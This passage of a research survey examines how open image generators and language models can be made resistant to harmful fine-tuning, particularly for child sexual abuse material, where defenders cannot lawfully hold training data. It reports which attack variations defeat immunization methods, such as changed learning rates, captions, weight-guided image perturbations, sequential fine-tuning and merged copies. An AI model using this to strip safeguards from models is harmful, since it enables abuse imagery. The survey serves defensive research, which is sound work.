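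Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA on versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, from which another method had already erased a concept. The erased concepts were ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and churches, and an image classifier measured how often the model drew the requested object. After erasure, the average was 1.3%. A short LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 45.5%, but only to 2.2% if they had applied IMMA first.

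It also reduced accuracy on the nine other objects from 70.6% to 49.3%. IMMA's objective has no L_keep term, so it doesn't directly penalise damage to the rest of the model. Limiting the changes to certain layers evidently didn't prevent that damage.

To compare results across concepts, Zheng and Yeh defined the similarity gap ratio (SGR). Let M_A be the similarity between real examples of the concept and what an attacker gets from the unprotected model, and M_I the similarity for the immunized model. Then

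SGR = (M_A − M_I) / M_A

If immunization lowers the similarity from 0.8 to 0.6, the SGR is 25%. Zero means no protection, and a negative value means the attacker did better on the immunized model. With DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a particular object from a few photographs, the average SGR was about 12% on one of the similarity measures, and it was negative for two of the ten objects.

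The defender's images mostly came from the model itself. For each artistic style or object, Zheng and Yeh used the original Stable Diffusion to generate 20 images for the immunization and another 20 for the attack. For nudity, they generated 4,703 images from prompts known to give unsafe results, found 351 that contained nudity, and used 50 for the defence and 50 for the attack. The attack restored detected nudity to about 40% of the original model's level without IMMA and about 20% with it.

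Generating the examples avoids the need to find data and is harmless for artistic styles, but for CSAM it would mean producing the abuse material itself. Using generated images also makes the test easy, because the defender's and the attacker's images come from the same generator. A real attacker would use photographs from elsewhere, and the test does not measure whether IMMA also protects against fine-tuning on those.

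### What each method consumes

The five methods need different kinds of harmful data:

| Method | Simulates an attack | Harmful prompts with harmful answers | Harmful images | Internal features of harmful inputs | Works with harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing models | Yes | Yes, as labelled examples of the task | No | No | No |
| TAR | Yes | Yes for refusals; for knowledge, text on the subject | No | Yes, in the initial safeguard for knowledge | No |
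| RepNoise | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Booster | Yes, one step | Yes | No | No | No |
| IMMA | Yes, one step at a time | No | Yes, with captions | No | No |

Four of the methods were built for language models and tested without harmful images, but they are no easier to use against CSAM. TAR, RepNoise and Booster require examples of harmful answers to prompts. In an image generator, the prompt is a caption and the answer is a picture, so the harmful answers would be the illegal images.

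Harmful prompts would be much easier to obtain lawfully than images, but none of the five defences can work with prompts alone. Vaccine, an earlier method from Booster's developers, comes close because it trains only on harmful prompts with safe answers. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, it gave some protection against the weakest attack and almost none against larger ones. Huang and colleagues also found it much weaker than Booster.

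If a hotline computed internal features from real CSAM and passed on only the numbers, it would have to recompute them throughout training, which amounts to taking part in the training. A network's features depend on its weights, which change with every update, so a file of features computed once would soon be out of date. Keeping the early layers fixed would slow this down, but RepNoise fails when those layers don't change. The law on this arrangement is also unsettled.

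### The argument that the defender cannot succeed

Together, the methods and the law suggest a simple argument:

1. Building resilience to a harm requires training against a simulated attack.
2. The simulation requires data like the attacker's.
3. The defender may not hold such data when the harm is CSAM.

If all three premises are true, the defender cannot build resilience to fine-tuning on CSAM, so anyone trying to solve the problem has to reject at least one of them.

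The best evidence that a defence needs to simulate an attack is the experiment in which self-destructing models lost their protection without the inner loop. RepNoise is a partial counterexample, since it gave some resistance without simulation in its developers' own tests. But it still used harmful examples, so switching to it doesn't help a defender who has none. A full counterexample would need neither the simulation nor the harmful examples. One approach, an idea behind condition-number immunization, is to slow fine-tuning in general by reshaping the loss so that gradient descent makes little progress. Another is to filter the original training data so thoroughly that the model never acquires the capability, which leaves the attacker with more to teach it. Some defences work from a written description of the harm or from safe examples, and these also count if they don't simulate an attack.

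The claim that a simulation needs data like the attacker's is the weakest of the three, mainly because nobody has established how similar the data must be. RepNoise failed when the attacker switched to another set of harmful questions, but TAR trained on ordinary biology and held up fairly well against hazardous biology. Gradients could explain both results, because the examples in a simulated attack affect the defence only through the gradients they produce. If lawful images pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as CSAM would, they would train nearly the same defence. But a defender can't compare the two directions without the real material.

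Training on substitute material relies on this possibility, as do attempts to block a combination of two permitted concepts, such as adult sexual content and children, because the defender can lawfully obtain examples of each. A simulation that uses only lawful data may still be illegal in Britain, because section 72 may cover the adapted copy.

The remaining obstacle is the law, which bars ordinary developers from training on CSAM but allows hotlines and the police to do so. A developer could therefore send the defence to an authorised body, which would run the training. This approach, called scoped access, changes who does the work and leaves the argument's technical claims unchallenged. TAR's training required eight high-end processors for a model that is small by current standards, so an authorised body would need substantial equipment and expert staff. Kale and colleagues note that law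 enforcement may lack both the budget and the technical expertise for this.

### Would existing methods do if developers applied them better?

Kale and colleagues consider the objection that child safety needs no fundamentally new techniques, only stronger and more consistent use of existing ones. Dataset cleaning, content filtering, adversarial testing and monitoring after release are also standard responses to disinformation, extremist content and intimate images shared without consent. On this view, developers have neglected known measures, and calling for new research gives them an excuse to wait.

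They reply that the legal and ethical limits on CSAM create hurdles that the other problems don't have, and that some of these hurdles call for entirely new techniques. They also expect methods developed under such limits to be useful for less restricted harms.

The objection is reasonable for measures that developers can apply today, such as removing known CSAM from training data by matching hashes, but it is much weaker for fine-tuning resilience. Developers can't apply IMMA or Booster to CSAM more consistently, because they can't lawfully apply either method to it at all. The existing methods also have problems besides the missing data. Even with all the data they needed, TAR failed against parameter-efficient attacks and IMMA damaged the model's other abilities.

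Governments could remove the legal barriers so that researchers could use the existing methods as they are, but Kale and colleagues argue that policy changes have to come with technical progress and draw on it. The results so far support them, because a research exemption would let a defender run these methods on the real material, but a defence that LoRA can defeat would still not stop offenders who use LoRA.

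## Training against substitute material

A defender who cannot legally hold CSAM can still simulate an attack with proxy data, which is lawful data used in place of restricted material to train or test a defence. If training on lawful images could prepare a model for the real attack, the defender would never need the illegal ones, and the claim that a simulation needs data like the attacker's would be false.

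### The sample gap and the concept gap

A defender's examples can differ from the attacker's in two ways. The **sample gap** is the difference between two sets of examples of the same harm. For example, a defender might use 20 pictures to immunize a model against Van Gogh's style, and an attacker might then fine-tune it on 20 others. The **concept gap** is the difference between the harm and a lawful concept that stands in for it. A defender who trains against adult nudity and hopes that the protection extends to CSAM faces both gaps.

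Researchers have mostly studied the sample gap. Rosati and colleagues include it in their formal conditions for a successful defence, which say that a defence built from one set of harmful examples should resist attacks that use a separate set. But both sets come from the same larger collection of harmful data, and a lawful substitute is by definition outside that collection.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) distinguishes three groups of harmful examples: those used to build a defence, unseen examples of the same kind, and examples of a different kind. Its defence blocks whatever crosses a threshold that the defender sets before release. A stricter setting catches more harmful data but also blocks more harmless data, which limits how far a defender can widen the protection.

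### What has to carry over

For a proxy-trained defence to work, fine-tuning on the substitute has to move the weights roughly as the real material would. One measure of agreement is the cosine between the two gradients:

cos = (g_proxy · g_harm) / (‖g_proxy‖ ‖g_harm‖)

The cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and the defender's simulated gradient equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If it is 0.5 and the attacker takes a step of length 1, the step has a component of 0.5 along the direction the defender simulated and a component of about 0.87 at right angles to it, which the simulation did not cover. The gradients also have to stay aligned throughout the attack, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

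The measure of success also has to carry over from the proxy to the real material. When an attack is simulated on proxy data, the resistance loss measures only how badly the attacked copy handles the proxy, and a copy that draws adult nudity badly could still learn to produce CSAM.

Many proxies are lawful because people have legitimate uses for them. A defence trained on such a proxy makes those uses harder, whether or not the protection carries over to the harmful material.

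### A test of mismatched attackers

The most thorough evidence on the sample gap comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They took immunized models and attacked them in ways that departed from the defender's simulation, usually changing one thing at a time. They tested four methods:

- **IMMA**, the image-generator defence that simulates fine-tuning on a chosen concept.
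- **MIMA**, a version of IMMA that immunizes against several concepts at once.
- **CLAMP**, which reshapes training so that even long fine-tuning towards the harm makes little progress.
- **CondNum**, or condition-number immunization, which slows training on a chosen image-classification task.

The researchers tested CLAMP on image generators, image classifiers and three small language models. The image tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones, so the researchers could run full attacks and measure the results. For image generators, the task was imitating one of five artists: Vincent van Gogh, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. For image classifiers, it was one of four recognition tasks, covering car models, dishes, flowers and vehicle makes. The language-model tests used harmful requests and answers.

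They scored protection with the similarity gap ratio (SGR), the percentage by which immunization lowers the attacker's result. For image generators, they averaged it over three measures of similarity to reference pictures. CLIP and DINO are neural networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers, which a program can compare. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look, so 1 − LPIPS measures similarity. These are the figures for IMMA and Van Gogh when the attacker did what the defender expected:

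| Measure | Similarity from the unprotected model | Similarity from the immunized model | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.8298 | 0.8002 | 3.58% |
| DINO | 0.4883 | 0.3521 | 27.88% |
| 1 − LPIPS | 0.6292 | 0.4946 | 21.42% |

For DINO, the calculation is (0.4883 − 0.3521) / 0.4883, or about 27.9%. The published figure differs slightly because Li, Wang and colleagues averaged the ratio over five points during fine-tuning. The mean of the three measures is (3.58 + 27.88 + 21.42) / 3 = 17.63%.

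An SGR of 17.63% means that the attacker's pictures were about a sixth less similar to the target, not that 17.63% of attacks failed. The size of this drop also varies widely across the three measures. Such a drop may spoil an imitation of an artist's style, but it might matter much less for CSAM, because a picture can match the attacker's examples poorly and still depict abuse.

### How much protection survived

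The table gives the average SGR over the five artists, calculated from Li, Wang and colleagues' results. Each of the last two rows shows the result for the larger of the two changes they tried.

| What differed from the defender's simulation | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Images only | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| Captions only | 9.1% | 23.6% |
| Images and captions, with small alterations to the images | 6.2% | 15.5% |
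| Learning rate | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Form of the released weights, with the same outputs | 8.1% | 9.6% |

When only the images differed, IMMA retained about two thirds of its protection, and CLAMP retained a slightly larger share. The average fell for every artist, but some drops were small. For Van Gogh under IMMA, the SGR fell from 17.6% to 15.5%, a difference within the variation between repeated runs.

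Changing only the captions weakened IMMA more, cutting its protection by half or nearly half for every artist. CLAMP's results varied more. Its SGR fell from 18.4% to 7.9% for Van Gogh, but only from 40.1% to 36.5% for Tyler Edlin.

No result is reported for an attack that changed only the images and captions. The combined attack also made slight alterations to the images, chosen using the released weights. It was usually the strongest of the data changes, though for Tyler Edlin under IMMA, new captions alone worked better. For Kelly McKernan under IMMA, the combined attack lowered the SGR from 23.6% to −1.5%. A negative SGR means that the immunized model was easier to misuse than the original, but the uncertainty is about 1.6 points, so it is safer to say that immunization gave no protection.

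The most damaging single change in the table was to the learning rate, not the data, and it left IMMA with less than a fifth of its protection. MIMA did even worse. Its average SGR over four groups of two or three artists fell from 20.8% to 8.2% with different captions and to −5.3% with a different learning rate, where it was negative for all four groups.

An SGR can also fall because the attack has become worse on the unprotected model, which would be no loss to the defender. Li, Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the attacker did get better results with the different learning rate: similarity from the unprotected model hardly changed, while similarity from the immunized models rose by 0.10 for IMMA and 0.13 for CLAMP.

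### Classifiers and language models

In the classification tests, the attacker kept the released network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its internal features. The main attack again used the released weights to alter the training images slightly. CondNum's SGR fell from 21.0% to −2.3% for car models and from 5.6% to −1.4% for flowers. It lost a smaller share for vehicle makes, falling from 35.6% to 26.6%. CLAMP's SGR fell from 20.6% to 4.8% for flowers and ended at −8.8% for vehicle makes.

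Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect on the food and flower tasks, so an attacker would be unlikely to find the damaging ones by chance. But an attacker could easily change the training algorithm, and doing so cut CondNum's SGR for vehicle makes from 35.6% to 10.1%.

In early language-model results, protection carried over to new examples from the same collection of harmful requests. Li, Wang and colleagues split the collection into 596 examples for the defence, 238 for the attack and 358 for testing. After fine-tuning on the 238 attack examples, which the defence had never used, the immunized models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of the test requests.

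CLAMP failed when the attacker added text to the training requests, again using the released weights to choose it. The harmful share rose to between 60% and 82%, and one model's SGR fell from 79.6% to −3.6%. This attack also made fine-tuning more effective on the unprotected models, so CLAMP's weaknesses explain only part of the rise.

### Attempts to anticipate the attacker

A defender who knows about these weaknesses could include them in the simulation. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this for captions by immunizing with five captions per artist instead of one. IMMA's average SGR was 18.8% against an attacker who used one of those five captions, but 8.8% against an attacker who used a different kind. The latter was no better than the 9.1% IMMA achieved with a single caption. The five were close variants of one another, so a more varied set might have done better.

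For the smaller of the two changes, they then let the defender simulate the attacker's exact learning rate. This preparation didn't help either method, though it should have made the case easy. IMMA's average SGR was 6.0%, compared with 6.8% when the defender hadn't prepared for the change, and CLAMP's was 14.7%, compared with 20.6%.

Preparing for an attack can sometimes help. Tamirisa and colleagues found that one attack raised their language model's score on hazardous biology questions to 63.9%. When they added a short version of that attack to the training of their defence, TAR, the score after the full attack fell to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. But they knew which attack to add because they had seen it succeed, and a defender can't lawfully run an attack with CSAM to learn whether it works.

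### What follows for a defender without CSAM

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that existing immunization cannot reliably protect released models. Their evidence supports this, but not all of it concerns substitute data. An attacker who used a different learning rate would cause just as much trouble for a defender who had the real material. Only the tests with different images, captions or examples measure the sample gap.

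In the image test, the attacker's pictures were also fairly similar to the defender's. The defender generated pictures with one version of Stable Diffusion, and the attacker used a newer version with the same prompt. Neither side used real paintings. Photographs from many cameras and places would probably differ more from a defender's examples.

A CSAM defender has the concept gap to deal with too. Let S_own be the SGR against an attacker whose data resemble the defender's, S_other the SGR against other examples of the same proxy concept, and S_harm the SGR against the restricted material. Then

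S_own − S_harm = (S_own − S_other) + (S_other − S_harm)

The first bracket is the loss from the sample gap, and the second is the loss from the concept gap. For IMMA, the sample-gap loss averaged 6.7 points when the images differed and 10.9 when the captions differed. Measuring the concept-gap loss for CSAM would require an attack with CSAM. If that loss exceeded 13.3 points in the images-only case, no protection would be left. It could be much smaller, but these experiments give no reason to expect that.

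### Generated examples

A defender with no examples of a harm might generate some with a model. This would remove the concept gap, because the generated examples would show the harm itself. The sample gap would remain, since an attacker would use real examples.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with CondNum. The defender knew only the names of the classes, such as the types of flower, and used an image generator to make pictures of those classes. The attacker trained on real photographs.

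| Task | SGR when the defender used real images | SGR when the defender used generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 21.0% | 6.7% |
| Flowers | 5.6% | −5.0% |
| Vehicle makes | 35.6% | 6.5% |

On all three tasks, the attacker's classifier ended training slightly more accurate when it started from the model immunized with generated images than when it started from the unprotected model. The defence had slowed the attacker earlier in training for car models and vehicle makes, but not for flowers, where the SGR was negative. This result covers only one method and one image generator, but it comes closest to the situation of a defender who can name a harm and has no real examples of it.

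The question hardly arises for CSAM, because generating the examples may itself be an offence. A defender can lawfully generate pictures of a substitute concept, but doing so reintroduces both gaps.

Text about weapons or biology is different, because researchers can often lawfully have a model write it. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes a method that needs only the name of a subject. A language model writes varied, textbook-style passages about the subject in three stages. The developer then uses these passages to train a model to lose its knowledge of the subject, which is called unlearning. The generated text worked as well as or better than expert-assembled collections.

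This result looks much better than the one for generated images, but the two experiments measured different things. The unlearning study measured how well a model lost the targeted knowledge while keeping its general abilities, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues measured what happened when an attacker retrained the model. Examples that are good enough for removing knowledge may not be good enough for preventing an attacker from restoring it.

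Generated text also becomes more dangerous as it improves, because the precision that may make a passage about a pathogen useful for training the defence could help an attacker if the passage leaked. A precise passage might also fall under export controls or Britain's terrorism laws. The defender therefore needs text that closely resembles the hazardous material but omits the hazardous information.

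### WMDP, a proxy built by experts

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents substitute material called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions are meant to measure whether a model has knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, without revealing that knowledge.

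They began by working out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack. Specialists then wrote questions about knowledge related to the hazard in one of three ways:

- A **precursor** is something a person would need to learn first. Removing it should also remove much of what builds on it.
- A **neighbour** is a topic close to the hazardous one but less sensitive.
- A **component** is one part of a dangerous whole. The writers chose components with mainly offensive uses, so that removing them would do less harm to defenders.

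At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more experts reviewed every question in biology and chemistry, which raised most of the concern. Lawyers then helped check the set against American export controls.

The paper describes 4,157 questions, but later researchers use a smaller version. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 questions, and *ICCU* (2026) breaks these down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

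Li, Pan and colleagues deliberately left the most dangerous knowledge out of WMDP. They also mostly avoided protective knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, because a model that lost it would be less useful to people trying to prevent harm. WMDP doesn't test whether a model can put facts together into a working plan. They therefore treat a low score as a sign that a model probably can't help much with causing harm, but not a high score as proof that it can.

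To check the proxy against more hazardous material, they used 122 biology questions that they had written but withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested two language models on the published and withheld questions, before and after unlearning. The models' accuracy was similar on both sets each time, so unlearning with only less sensitive material had also removed more sensitive knowledge.

This test does measure a concept gap, and the result is encouraging, but the gap was probably narrow because the same specialists wrote both sets with the same kinds of attack in mind. No one can repeat the check for CSAM without a hotline or the police, because a developer can't legally keep a private set of images the way Li, Pan and colleagues kept 122 questions.

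The check also does not measure resistance to fine-tuning. Their unlearning method, CUT, lowered one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But they state that it does not stop people from retraining an open model on the removed knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues later tested RMU on a different model. *Exploration Hacking* treats RMU as another name for CUT. That model's biology score was 31.2% after unlearning and averaged 57.7% after fine-tuning attacks.

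### Evidence on the concept gap

No published study appears to have measured the concept gap for an immunized image generator. The closest evidence, from language models, is mixed.

The best result for proxy training is TAR's defence against hazardous biology, which its developers trained on less hazardous biology text. The defended model scored close to random guessing after almost all of the 28 attacks, but only four of those attacks used the more hazardous text. The others used harmless text or text already used to train the defence. The average over all 28 attacks is therefore weak evidence about the concept gap.

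The four attacks matter because two of them ran for 5,000 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR resisted attacks of that strength on unseen data. But the "hazardous" text was itself a proxy, because it consisted of the published research papers that accompany WMDP and relate to the benchmark's questions. The experiment therefore shows that protection carries over from general to specialist biology, but leaves open whether it would extend to instructions for a weapon. Tamirisa and colleagues ran this test only for biology because they couldn't find equally good unseen text for chemistry or computer security.

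Other researchers use the same papers to simulate attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, calls them "biothreat proxy" text. If a defender trains on a proxy and a tester attacks with the same one, the test won't reveal the concept gap between the proxy and the real harmful material.

Rosati and colleagues' results for their defence, RepNoise, show that protection depends on how closely the attacker's data resembles the defender's. When they defended a model with 5,000 examples and attacked it with 5,000 others from the same collection, its harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.12, compared with as much as 0.76 for the unprotected model. Protection also extended to kinds of harm they had left out of the defence. But a defence trained on harmful questions and answers did not stop an attacker from training the model to write toxic text. Both tasks are harmful, so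 this experiment did not test a lawful substitute, but the failure suggests that protection may not extend far beyond the task the defender chose.

Li, Wang and colleagues found a related pattern inside an image generator. They measured how much IMMA's changes to the weights amplified the signal from different words in a prompt. The changes made the signal from the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times stronger and the signal from other artists' names 11 to 15 times stronger, but left random signals about the same. The effect evidently extends to neighbouring concepts but is much stronger for the one the defender named. This is only a hint about resistance to fine-tuning, because amplification isn't the same as resistance.

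A researcher could test this directly and fairly easily, using only lawful pictures, by immunizing a model against Thomas Kinkade's style, fine-tuning it on Kelly McKernan's, and comparing the SGR with that of a model immunized against McKernan's. Repeating this for other pairs of concepts would show how quickly protection fades as the concepts become less similar. It would still be hard to place CSAM on that scale, because a developer can't measure how similar it is to the nearest lawful substitute.

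## Blocking a combination of two permitted concepts

Concept fusion is a model's ability to combine things it learned from separate pictures. It lets an attacker produce a harmful capability from harmless data. For CSAM, a defender may have examples of both concepts, adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children, so the lack of data is a smaller problem than in an attack that uses CSAM itself. But the defence has to stop the model from combining the two concepts while still letting people teach it either one.

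### The hair-and-eyeglasses experiment

Kale and colleagues demonstrated concept fusion with harmless attributes from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to train image generators with 295 million parameters each. The training set for each model contained 4,000 pictures of people with a chosen hair colour and no eyeglasses, and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with eyeglasses and some other hair colour. No training picture showed the chosen hair colour together with eyeglasses.

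The researchers first measured how often a model drew blondes in eyeglasses when given no label or only an average of the two labels. The rate was about 0.1% with 750 eyeglasses pictures in the training set and 1.5% with 1,000, so a third more of these pictures made the combination about 15 times as common.

These rates measure the model's tendency, or what it does without much guidance. To measure its capability, the researchers steered generation towards both attributes, this time with black hair. The model drew the combination 9% of the time after training on 64 eyeglasses pictures, and 27% after training on 250. The change of hair colour may explain part of the difference from the earlier rates, but the difference is too large to ignore. A developer who measured only the tendency might conclude that 250 pictures were too few to matter.

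Even the low rates offer little protection. If a model produces the combination with probability r per picture, the chance of at least one success in n pictures is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 pictures at a rate of 0.1%, 200 at 1.5% and 10 at 27%. Someone with their own copy of a model can easily generate 3,000 pictures and discard the failures.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and Lee, 2024) found a similar gap in models trained on simple artificial images. Interventions inside the models showed that a model could manipulate a concept before ordinary prompts could bring the ability out. A model that fails when prompted may therefore already have the capability.

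### Why combined abilities appear suddenly

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the sharp threshold. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set contained large red circles and three variants, each with one property changed. They then asked the models to generate combinations that were not in the training set.

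The model learned to change two properties at once after about 20 passes through the data. At around the 40th pass, it abruptly learned to draw small blue triangles, which differ from large red circles in size, colour and shape. It learned to change colour last, and until then it couldn't combine all three changes, however well it handled shape and size.

Okawa and colleagues compare this to a logical AND, because the model needs every component skill at the same time. In their simplified account, the model has a probability p of learning each skill at each step, independently of the others. The probability that it has learned all n skills by step t is

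P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If each of three skills has a 50% chance of being in place, the chance that all three are in place is only 12.5%. At 90% each, it rises to 73%. Steady improvement in the individual skills therefore looks like a sudden jump in the ability to combine them. In a repeat of the test on CelebA faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour, the pattern held only partly.

If the account is right, it is awkward for a defender. Suppose a model draws concept A correctly with probability q_A and concept B with probability q_B, and draws them together with probability q_A × q_B. At 0.9 each, the combination succeeds 81% of the time. Pushing it down to 1% by weakening both parts equally would leave each at 0.1, and the model would be useless for either. The defender needs an extra factor c, so that

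q_AB = c × q_A × q_B

where c measures how well the model puts the two concepts together. A good defence would make c very small and leave q_A and q_B alone.

One of the experiments produced something like this by accident. When small shapes appeared in the training data only as triangles, the model drew small triangles even when asked for small circles. It could draw circles and small shapes, but not small circles. Fine-tuning on further combinations did not fix this, which suggests that a failure to combine concepts can survive some fine-tuning, at least in a very small model. But separating the concepts in the training data does not reliably cause the failure. Kale and colleagues also kept eyeglasses apart from the chosen hair colour, and their models combined them anyway.

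### The property that a defence needs

Imagine that a hairdresser wants to fine-tune a released model on pictures of blonde hair, and an optician wants to fine-tune it on pictures of eyeglasses. For the sake of the example, blondes in eyeglasses are forbidden. Call blonde hair A and eyeglasses B. The defence has to meet three conditions:

- Fine-tuning on A alone works, so the hairdresser gets a model that draws blonde hair well.
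- Fine-tuning on B alone works, so the optician gets a model that draws eyeglasses well.
- Fine-tuning on A and B does not yield A with B.

To write this exactly, let F(θ, D) be the weights that result from fine-tuning θ on the data D, and let q(θ) be how well a model with weights θ draws something. With original weights θ₀ and protected weights θₚ, the conditions are

q_A(F(θₚ, D_A)) ≈ q_A(F(θ₀, D_A))

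q_B(F(θₚ, D_B)) ≈ q_B(F(θ₀, D_B))

q_AB(F(θₚ, D_A ∪ D_B)) ≈ 0

D_A and D_B are the two sets of pictures, and D_A ∪ D_B is both sets together. Blocking the parts separately satisfies only the last condition:

| Defence | Can the hairdresser teach blonde hair? | Can the optician teach eyeglasses? | Can an attacker get blondes in eyeglasses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block eyeglasses | Yes | No | No |
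| Block blonde hair and eyeglasses separately | No | No | No |
| Block only the combination | Yes | Yes | No |

The formula for the combination assumes that the attacker mixes the two sets of pictures. An attacker might instead train on one set and then the other, since the defence deliberately allows each stage. After fine-tuning on blonde hair, the weights are no longer θₚ, and the three conditions don't cover how the new weights will respond to pictures of eyeglasses. A defence trained only against mixed data could therefore fail against this attack. The attacker might lose the first concept while teaching the second. Okawa and colleagues saw new concepts overwrite old ones during fine-tuning, though again in a very small model.

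An attacker might also fine-tune one copy of the model on each part and merge the copies, or need to fine-tune on only one part. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) used children wearing glasses as a lawful proxy and found that fine-tuning on the missing part alone nearly restored the combination in models trained on filtered data. So the last condition has to hold for fine-tuning on either part alone, for fine-tuning on both in any order, and for merged copies, up to the budget the defender claims.

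Lawful data on both concepts also isn't enough to simulate an attack. The inner loop could fine-tune a copy of the model on A and B, although for CSAM even that copy might be illegal in Britain. The outer loop then has to measure whether the copy can draw A with B, usually by computing its loss on pictures of the combination. Such pictures are easy to find for blondes in eyeglasses, but for CSAM they are the restricted material. A defender would need a measure that works from the separate parts or from text.

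### Immunizing against several concepts at once

Zheng and Yeh designed IMMA for one concept at a time. They also ran it three times in a row, on castles, chairs and guitars. The resulting model resisted one kind of adaptation to all three, but they warned that repeated runs may do more damage to other concepts.

Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, then developed a method called MIMA, which handles the concepts together. Each round of training has three steps:

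1. For each target concept, copy the model and take one fine-tuning step on pictures of that concept.
2. Merge the copies into a single model.
3. Change the original weights so that the merged model does worse on every target concept.

For N concepts, the third step maximises

Σₙ L(xₙ, cₙ; Merge(θ′₁, …, θ′_N))

Here xₙ and cₙ are the pictures and caption for concept n, θ′ₙ is the copy fine-tuned on it, and L is the usual diffusion loss. For some of the weights that connect the prompt to the picture, the merge finds values that reproduce each copy's response to its own concept while changing the response to ordinary concepts as little as possible. It averages all the other weights. The whole merge is differentiable, so the algorithm can compute how a small change to the original weights would affect the merged model.

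Zheng and Yeh tested MIMA on ten groups of two or three artistic styles that another method had already erased. After a LoRA attack, the similarity gap ratio averaged 24.4% over all groups and three measures of similarity. It averaged 5.4% when they ran IMMA on one pooled set of pictures, so pooling the concepts worked much less well than treating each one separately. In a test on groups of three objects, fine-tuning brought the erased objects back in 39.0% of pictures without immunization and 1.4% with MIMA. Accuracy on other objects was 77.1%, compared with 81.7% before immunization. Li, Wang and colleagues found that much of this protection disappeared when the attack differed from the simulated one.

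MIMA's objective sums a loss for each concept and has no term for their combination. If the defender chose blonde hair and eyeglasses as targets, MIMA would try to make both hard to learn, which would hinder the hairdresser's and the optician's fine-tuning (third row of the table). The defender could instead enter "blondes in eyeglasses" as a single target, but MIMA would then need pictures of the combination, and for CSAM the defender has no access to such pictures.

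### Research on erasing combinations

No published method appears to satisfy all three conditions. The closest work, from 2025 and 2026, uses erasure to stop a model from drawing a combination when asked, while still letting it draw each concept separately. This work does not establish what happens when someone fine-tunes the model afterwards.

Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, introduced a method called CoGFD. One of their examples is underage drinking: the model should refuse to combine children with wine but still draw each separately. Because many different prompts describe the same scene, a language model first lists combinations with the same theme and breaks them into parts. CoGFD then fine-tunes the image generator to minimise

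α exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) exp(Σᵢ D(cᵢ))

D(p) is the difference between the new model's noise predictions for prompt p and the original model's, m is the forbidden combination, and the cᵢ are its parts. The number α balances the two terms. The first term falls as the predictions for the combination move away from the original model's, and the second rises if the predictions for the parts move too. The method compares predictions only early in generation, when the main shapes form.

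In one test, a score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for the combinations, but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for the individual concepts. Nie and colleagues also trained on one combination from each of ten harmful themes and tested the other 99. CoGFD produced fewer inappropriate pictures than five other erasure methods on every theme.

CoGFD is promising for restricted material because its loss uses prompts and needs no pictures of the combination. A defender who applied it to CSAM would still have to run a model on prompts for CSAM, and would need legal advice even if the model never finished a picture. The main experiments also test the erased model only with prompts. They don't test whether fine-tuning on the two permitted concepts separately restores the combination, which is the attack that matters here.

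*Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) stops a model from drawing an object in chosen styles, such as weapons in cartoons, but lets it still draw the object in other styles and other objects in those styles. The method keeps a running average of the model's internal features for the object in permitted styles. It pulls permitted pictures towards that average and pushes forbidden ones away. After it erased six combinations together, the object was unrecognisable in 87.1% of the forbidden pictures and still recognisable in 89.4% of the permitted ones. An older method, which erased the combinations one after another, blocked all the forbidden pictures but left the object recognisable in only 11.9% of the permitted ones. The new method is much more selective, but it trains on pictures of the forbidden combination, so a developer couldn't use it against CSAM. Its main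 experiments also don't include a fine-tuning attack.

Erasing a combination cleanly may be difficult because a model can use the same components for the parts and the whole. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that existing methods rest on the assumption that each concept can be suppressed independently, and that this assumption fails when the concepts activate overlapping regions of the network. In a small example from *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), 7 neurons were identified as important to both "Cat" and "Cat on a Table", 17 only to "Cat", and 20 only to "Cat on a Table".

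On a companion website to *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues propose finding the neurons that enable harmful combinations and reducing their influence. The cat example suggests that some neurons may be specific enough to target. But an attacker who has the weights can retrain those neurons, so this method would also need some protection against fine-tuning. Blocking the wider combination of children and nudity could also prevent a model from generating lawful pictures, such as the children's medical imagery that Kale and colleagues mention.

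## Defences built from a description of the harm or from safe examples

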